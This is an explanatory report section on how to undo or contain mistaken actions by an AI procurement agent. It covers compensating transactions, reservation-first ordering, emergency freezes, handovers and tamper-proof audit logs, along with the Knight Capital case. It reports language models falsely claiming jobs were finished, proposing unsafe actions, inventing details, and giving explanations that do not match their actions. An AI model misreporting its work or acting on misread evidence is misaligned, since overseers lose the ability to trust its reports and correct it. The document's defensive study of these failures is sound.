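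Zhu and colleagues built 37 simulated cases from 20 scenarios, including expired identifiers, slow records and reversals that got no reply. A planner that looked several steps ahead safely completed 28 of them, as did each of three simpler methods with the same safety check. Each of the four methods handed six cases to a person and left three unresolved. In one of the failures, the action had succeeded, but no available evidence could prove it. The planner spent slightly less on simulated fees (188 units, against 191 to 195) but took about 70 times as long to choose its actions, so a contractor could start with fixed rules.

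In a separate test, two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, proposed the actions, with the same safety check in place. Each model attempted 29 cases twice, once with only the evidence and once with the planner's recommendation as well.

| | Evidence only | With the planner's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases safely completed | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
| Actions proposed | 399 | 272 |
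| Proposals blocked as unsafe | 317 | 123 |
| False claims that the job was finished | 218 | 76 |

The cases came from 19 families of similar tasks. With the recommendation, the number completed increased in eight families and did not change in the other 11. If the recommendation had no effect, the chance of all eight changes going the same way would be 2 in 256, or about 0.8%.

More worryingly, the models proposed an unsafe action about four times in five even when they were given the evidence. Larger models would probably do better, but code can apply the rules for a safe retry without using a model.

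The tests also gave the controller a complete list of the ways each service might behave, including every possible delay. No contractor has such a list, and if a real bank takes longer than any delay on it, the controller could approve a second payment while the first is still on its way.

### The saga pattern

Once the contractor knows what happened, it can start reversing the change. The usual method is the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987 for long database jobs. They split a job into steps and gave each step a compensating action to offset it. If the fourth step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for steps three, two and one, in that order.

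Suppose the agent moves the cold store's crane because of the storm. The job has three steps.

| Step | Compensating action | What may be lost anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree a later delivery date with supplier A | Ask for the old date back | A's space on the original ship |
| 2. Move the crane, for €10,000 | Move it back, for another €10,000 | Both fees, and the old slot if someone else has taken it |
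| 3. Bring crews in early, for €12,000 | Stand the crews down | Wages for work already done |

Undoing changes in reverse order matters because later changes depend on earlier ones. The crews are free to pave the yard early only because the crane isn't coming yet. If the agent restored the crane's original date first, the same crews would be due in two places at once.

#### Where it breaks

Unlike a bank that can restore a database record exactly, the contractor has to pay to restore a booking. Suppose the agent moved the crane after misreading a 40% chance of closure as 90%. The next morning, leaving the crane in its later slot would cost another €57,000, for the early crews and three late days. Moving it back would cost €10,000 plus, at a 40% chance of closure, an expected €46,800 in storm costs. Undoing the mistake would therefore save €200, which is hardly enough to justify rebooking.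 If a new forecast put the chance at 5%, moving back would save €41,150. The agent therefore has to compare costs again before it reverses a wrong change.

The old slot may also be gone. If the agent undoes its changes in reverse order, it stands the crews down and then learns that the crane company has given the slot away. The building will be six days late instead of three. The extra delay costs €45,000, and standing the crews down saves only €12,000, so the contractor is €33,000 worse off than if the agent had undone nothing. To avoid this, the agent should find out whether each change can be reversed, and at what price, before it reverses any of them.

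Notices are even harder to undo. Once supplier A has received the cancellation, the contractor can only send a second email asking A to disregard it. By then A may have sold the steel to someone else, and supplier B may have started cutting its own. A compensating action that depends on another company is a request, which that company can refuse, charge for or leave unanswered. If the company doesn't answer, the contractor again doesn't know the outcome.

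The pattern also needs a trigger, which in ordinary software is a failed step. But every step succeeded on the night the agent switched suppliers, so automatic rollback would not have started until a person or a separate check flagged the switch as a mistake.

### Tests of automatic undoing

#### SagaLLM

SagaLLM, from Chang and Geng, applies the pattern to groups of AI agents. It records what each agent has done, how to reverse it and which later steps depend on it. In the design's travel example, if a flight booking fails, the software cancels the hotels and trains that depend on it, though cancellation fees may still apply.

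The March 2025 experiments tested planning. In a version of REALM-Bench's wedding task, Pat drives to the airport to collect two guests. At 1:00 pm an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat set off for the airport just after 1:00, although he had already been there at 12:40. Claude 3.7 mentioned the accident but left Pat's driving time unchanged.

Chang and Geng avoid this by keeping a log that the model can't rewrite and applying the delay only to the rest of the journey:

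new travel time = time already driven + (delay factor × time remaining).

If Pat is ten minutes into a 40-minute drive when travel times triple, the whole drive takes 10 + (3 × 30) = 100 minutes. The agent needs the same log to undo a change, since it can't move the crane back if it has no record of moving it.

The evidence is a set of example schedules, with no success rates. Although Chang and Geng state that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, they also describe GPT-o1's plan as feasible but not very precise. The experiments show why an agent needs a reliable history, but they provide little evidence about whether SagaLLM can reverse real bookings, because no supplier or airline had to agree to a cancellation.

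#### Robust Agent Compensation

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that decides when to undo an agent's actions, instead of leaving that decision to the language model. The software logs every action. After an error, it retries the action if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it reverses every logged action, starting with the most recent. Developers can list the action that undoes each one, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and the details it needs, such as the confirmation number. A language model fills in any pairs they leave out.

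On five REALM-Bench tasks whose instructions described the possible failures, an agent with RAC and an ordinary agent both completed every run. They differed on three new tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In the hardest, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two.

| System | Runs completed, of nine |
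|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 |
| Ordinary agent told how to recover | 3 |
| SagaLLM | 4 |
| RAC | 8 |

Nine runs is a very small sample. Perera and colleagues also had to repair the published SagaLLM code to make it work, so the original might have scored differently. When they removed the limits on one task, their version of SagaLLM went through ten rounds of re-planning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions. In a simulation these actions use only computing time, but a contractor would pay a fee or annoy a supplier with each one.

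RAC completed the flight task in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. Perera and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 invented details. Three runs per model are too few to establish that, but the results are a reason to repeat recovery tests after every change of model.

RAC's riskiest assumption is that an action with no known opposite has no side effects. This makes sense for printing a line of text, but a cancellation notice has no opposite either, so RAC could treat the €180,000 email as harmless. A contractor should instead treat any action without a listed opposite as irreversible. RAC also reverses everything after a failure it can't fix, so it could cancel the crane because one crew booking was refused.

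#### Mnemosyne

A compensating action can itself be a mistake, so *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) treats every change and reversal as a proposal. Ordinary code checks each proposal against a set of rules and the current state of the plan before recording it as accepted. The code blocks the reversal of a step while later steps depend on it. For example, an agent could not cancel supplier B's steel while the crane booking relied on that delivery. The code also stops a repair from deleting the evidence of the problem it was meant to solve.

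Chang and Geng ran four cases through Temporal, a widely used system for running long jobs, with ordinary checks on format and duplicates. One case was valid. The others were a plan based on old information, a repair that destroyed evidence, and a reversal that left later steps without the step they relied on. Temporal accepted all four. With Mnemosyne's rules added, it accepted only the valid one. The rules were written with these hazards in mind, so the test shows that they work as designed. It doesn't measure how many unforeseen hazards a real project would contain.

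Four sets of live language models then proposed 40 changes to plans already under way. Mnemosyne accepted 24, none of which broke its rules, and rejected the other 16. The checks slowed the system by 5% to 7%, which is small compared with the harm a wrong order can do.

Mnemosyne's protection depends on the rules being complete and on the agent having no other way to act. If no rule compares a remedy's cost with the loss it prevents, Mnemosyne would accept the switch to supplier B. Chang and Geng didn't evaluate how it handles timeouts and failed external actions, so their results don't cover a deposit with no confirmation.

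### Reserve first, commit last

Since undoing is unreliable, the contractor should arrange each change so that there is little to undo. Software engineers do this with a pattern called try-confirm-cancel, in which a request stays provisional until the sender confirms it. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) argue that services used by AI agents should work this way by default. Their experiments involve only computer code, which is easy to restore, but they note that actions in supply chains take effect at once and often can't be reversed.

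For a change of supplier, the steps would be:

1. Reserve. The agent asks supplier B to hold the steel until noon and the crane company to hold the current slot.
2. Verify. Software checks the forecast against its source, confirms that all the reservations are still valid and compares the total cost with the loss it would avoid. A person approves the whole change.
3. Commit, with the irreversible steps last. The agent confirms the order with B, and only after B accepts does it cancel supplier A's.

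If the agent had started by reserving the steel on the night of the switch, the cost comparison would have exposed the mistake before anything was final. The agent would have released the steel, and the contractor would have lost at most a small holding fee.

The agent should also order the actions in the final step so that any that could fail come before the first irreversible one, because after that it can no longer back out easily.

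Reservations have limits. If B holds the steel until noon but the crane company holds the slot only until ten, the agent has to finish by ten or start again. Many suppliers won't hold anything without a fee, especially in a storm, when every customer is asking. Agents that reserve more than they need could make this worse, and suppliers would be right to start charging.

### Stopping the agent

Switching off an agent halfway through a job can leave the order with supplier A cancelled and the replacement order with supplier B not yet placed. It also doesn't stop payments that the bank has already queued. A safe stop has to leave the project in a state where people can take it over.

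To freeze new commitments, the separate program that carries out the agent's requests should refuse all of them, including any that someone has already approved. The freeze has to cover email as well as orders and payments, because the agent can make promises in writing. It also has to cover scheduled jobs and any other agents that react to changes in the plan. Nobody should rely on telling the agent to stop. Several people should be able to trigger the freeze from a phone, so nobody has to run to a computer as Summer Yue did.

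**Essential payments and site safety work should continue during a freeze.** Wages, insurance, site security and fuel for the pumps that keep an excavation dry can't wait for an investigation. The contractor should list these payments in advance, with fixed amounts, and have a person or a simple payment schedule take them over. During the freeze, payments should go only to bank accounts that were on file before the trouble started, in case a fraudster caused it. If essential work continues, a false alarm does little harm and people will be less afraid to use the freeze.

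To find out what is still pending, someone should classify every recent action as done, not sent or unknown, using the bank's and suppliers' records as well as the agent's log.

**Hand over to a named person.** A message to a shared inbox isn't enough, because each reader may assume that another is dealing with it. The person needs the authority to call suppliers and agree costs, and a deputy in case they don't answer. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handover include the requests made, their known effects, whatever remains uncertain, the work still owed, the actions now permitted and the resources already used. If someone had stopped the cold store's agent at 22:15, with no reply from the bank, the note might read:

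| Item | Handover at 22:15 |
|---|---|
| Done | Supplier A received the cancellation at 22:03. Supplier B accepted the order at 22:05 |
| Unknown | €108,000 deposit to B, sent at 22:07, no reply from the bank |
| Not sent | Cancellation of the lorries at the port |
| Still owed | B's deposit, if the bank hasn't paid it |
| Do next | Call supplier A tonight and ask it to reinstate the order. Check the bank's records after 22:22 |
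| Do not do | Send a second deposit before that check |
| Committed so far | €288,000, counting the deposit as paid |
| In charge | The project manager, then the deputy, with names and phone numbers |

The agent should restart only after people have settled the unknown items and found the cause. It should then read the current state of the project rather than rely on its notes, which may still contain the mistake.

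### Knight Capital

Under pressure, people often try to fix a fault while the system is still running. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes a disastrous example in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight was a large American stockbroker that used an automated system, with no AI, to send orders to stock exchanges.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that ran this system, but a technician missed one of them. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. When trading opened on 1 August, the old function began sending orders. It did not track whether customers' orders had already been filled, so it kept sending more.

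Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The signal then activated the old function on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. The Commission found that Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it malfunctioned. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them that way.

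Going back to the last working version is normally sensible. It failed here because Knight hadn't yet identified the faulty code. Halting the orders first would have limited the loss even if the diagnosis was wrong.

The cold store's project manager could make the same kind of mistake at 07:30 by telling the agent to "go back to supplier A". The agent might reorder from A without cancelling B, leaving the contractor with two loads of steel on order, totalling €1,980,000. If the instruction to avoid delay were still in place, the agent might cancel A again at the next storm warning and incur a second €180,000 fee. The project manager should freeze the agent first, then phone both suppliers.

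### The records needed to reconstruct an error

An investigator must be able to trace a wrong payment to the information that led to it. The agent's own account isn't enough, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what it did. Its working memory also disappears or gets summarised. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes storing an agent's results, the evidence for them and the data needed for recovery outside the model, so that people can still audit a job after that memory has gone. The system was built for data analysis, but a purchasing agent also needs these records kept outside the model.

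| What the investigator needs to know | Record |
|---|---|
| What information the agent had | Each forecast and email as it arrived, with the time |
| How the agent read it | The event, probability and dates it extracted, beside the original words |
| What it was trying to do | Its full instructions, its limits and the model version |
| Which options it considered | Each option with its cost |
| Who approved the action | The person, the time and a copy of the page they saw |
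| What it sent | The exact request, its identifier and the time of every attempt |
| What came back | The reply, or a note that none arrived |
| What else changed | Every later action, labelled with the event that started it |

For the switch to supplier B, the second row would show the misread forecast, and the third would show the instruction to avoid delay. The fourth would show whether the agent ever compared the switch with moving the crane.

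The software should save each request before sending it, because a crash could otherwise leave no record of a payment. It should also save rejected requests, since overseers would want to know about twenty failed attempts to change a supplier's bank details. It should keep copies of the model's answers because the same model may answer differently the next day, and its provider may withdraw it.

The agent must not be able to edit these records. Zhang points out that an administrator with direct access to the database could still alter them, so the contractor should send a copy to a system that a different person controls. The contractor should keep the records for at least as long as a supplier or client can bring a claim, which on a building contract can be many years after the work is finished.
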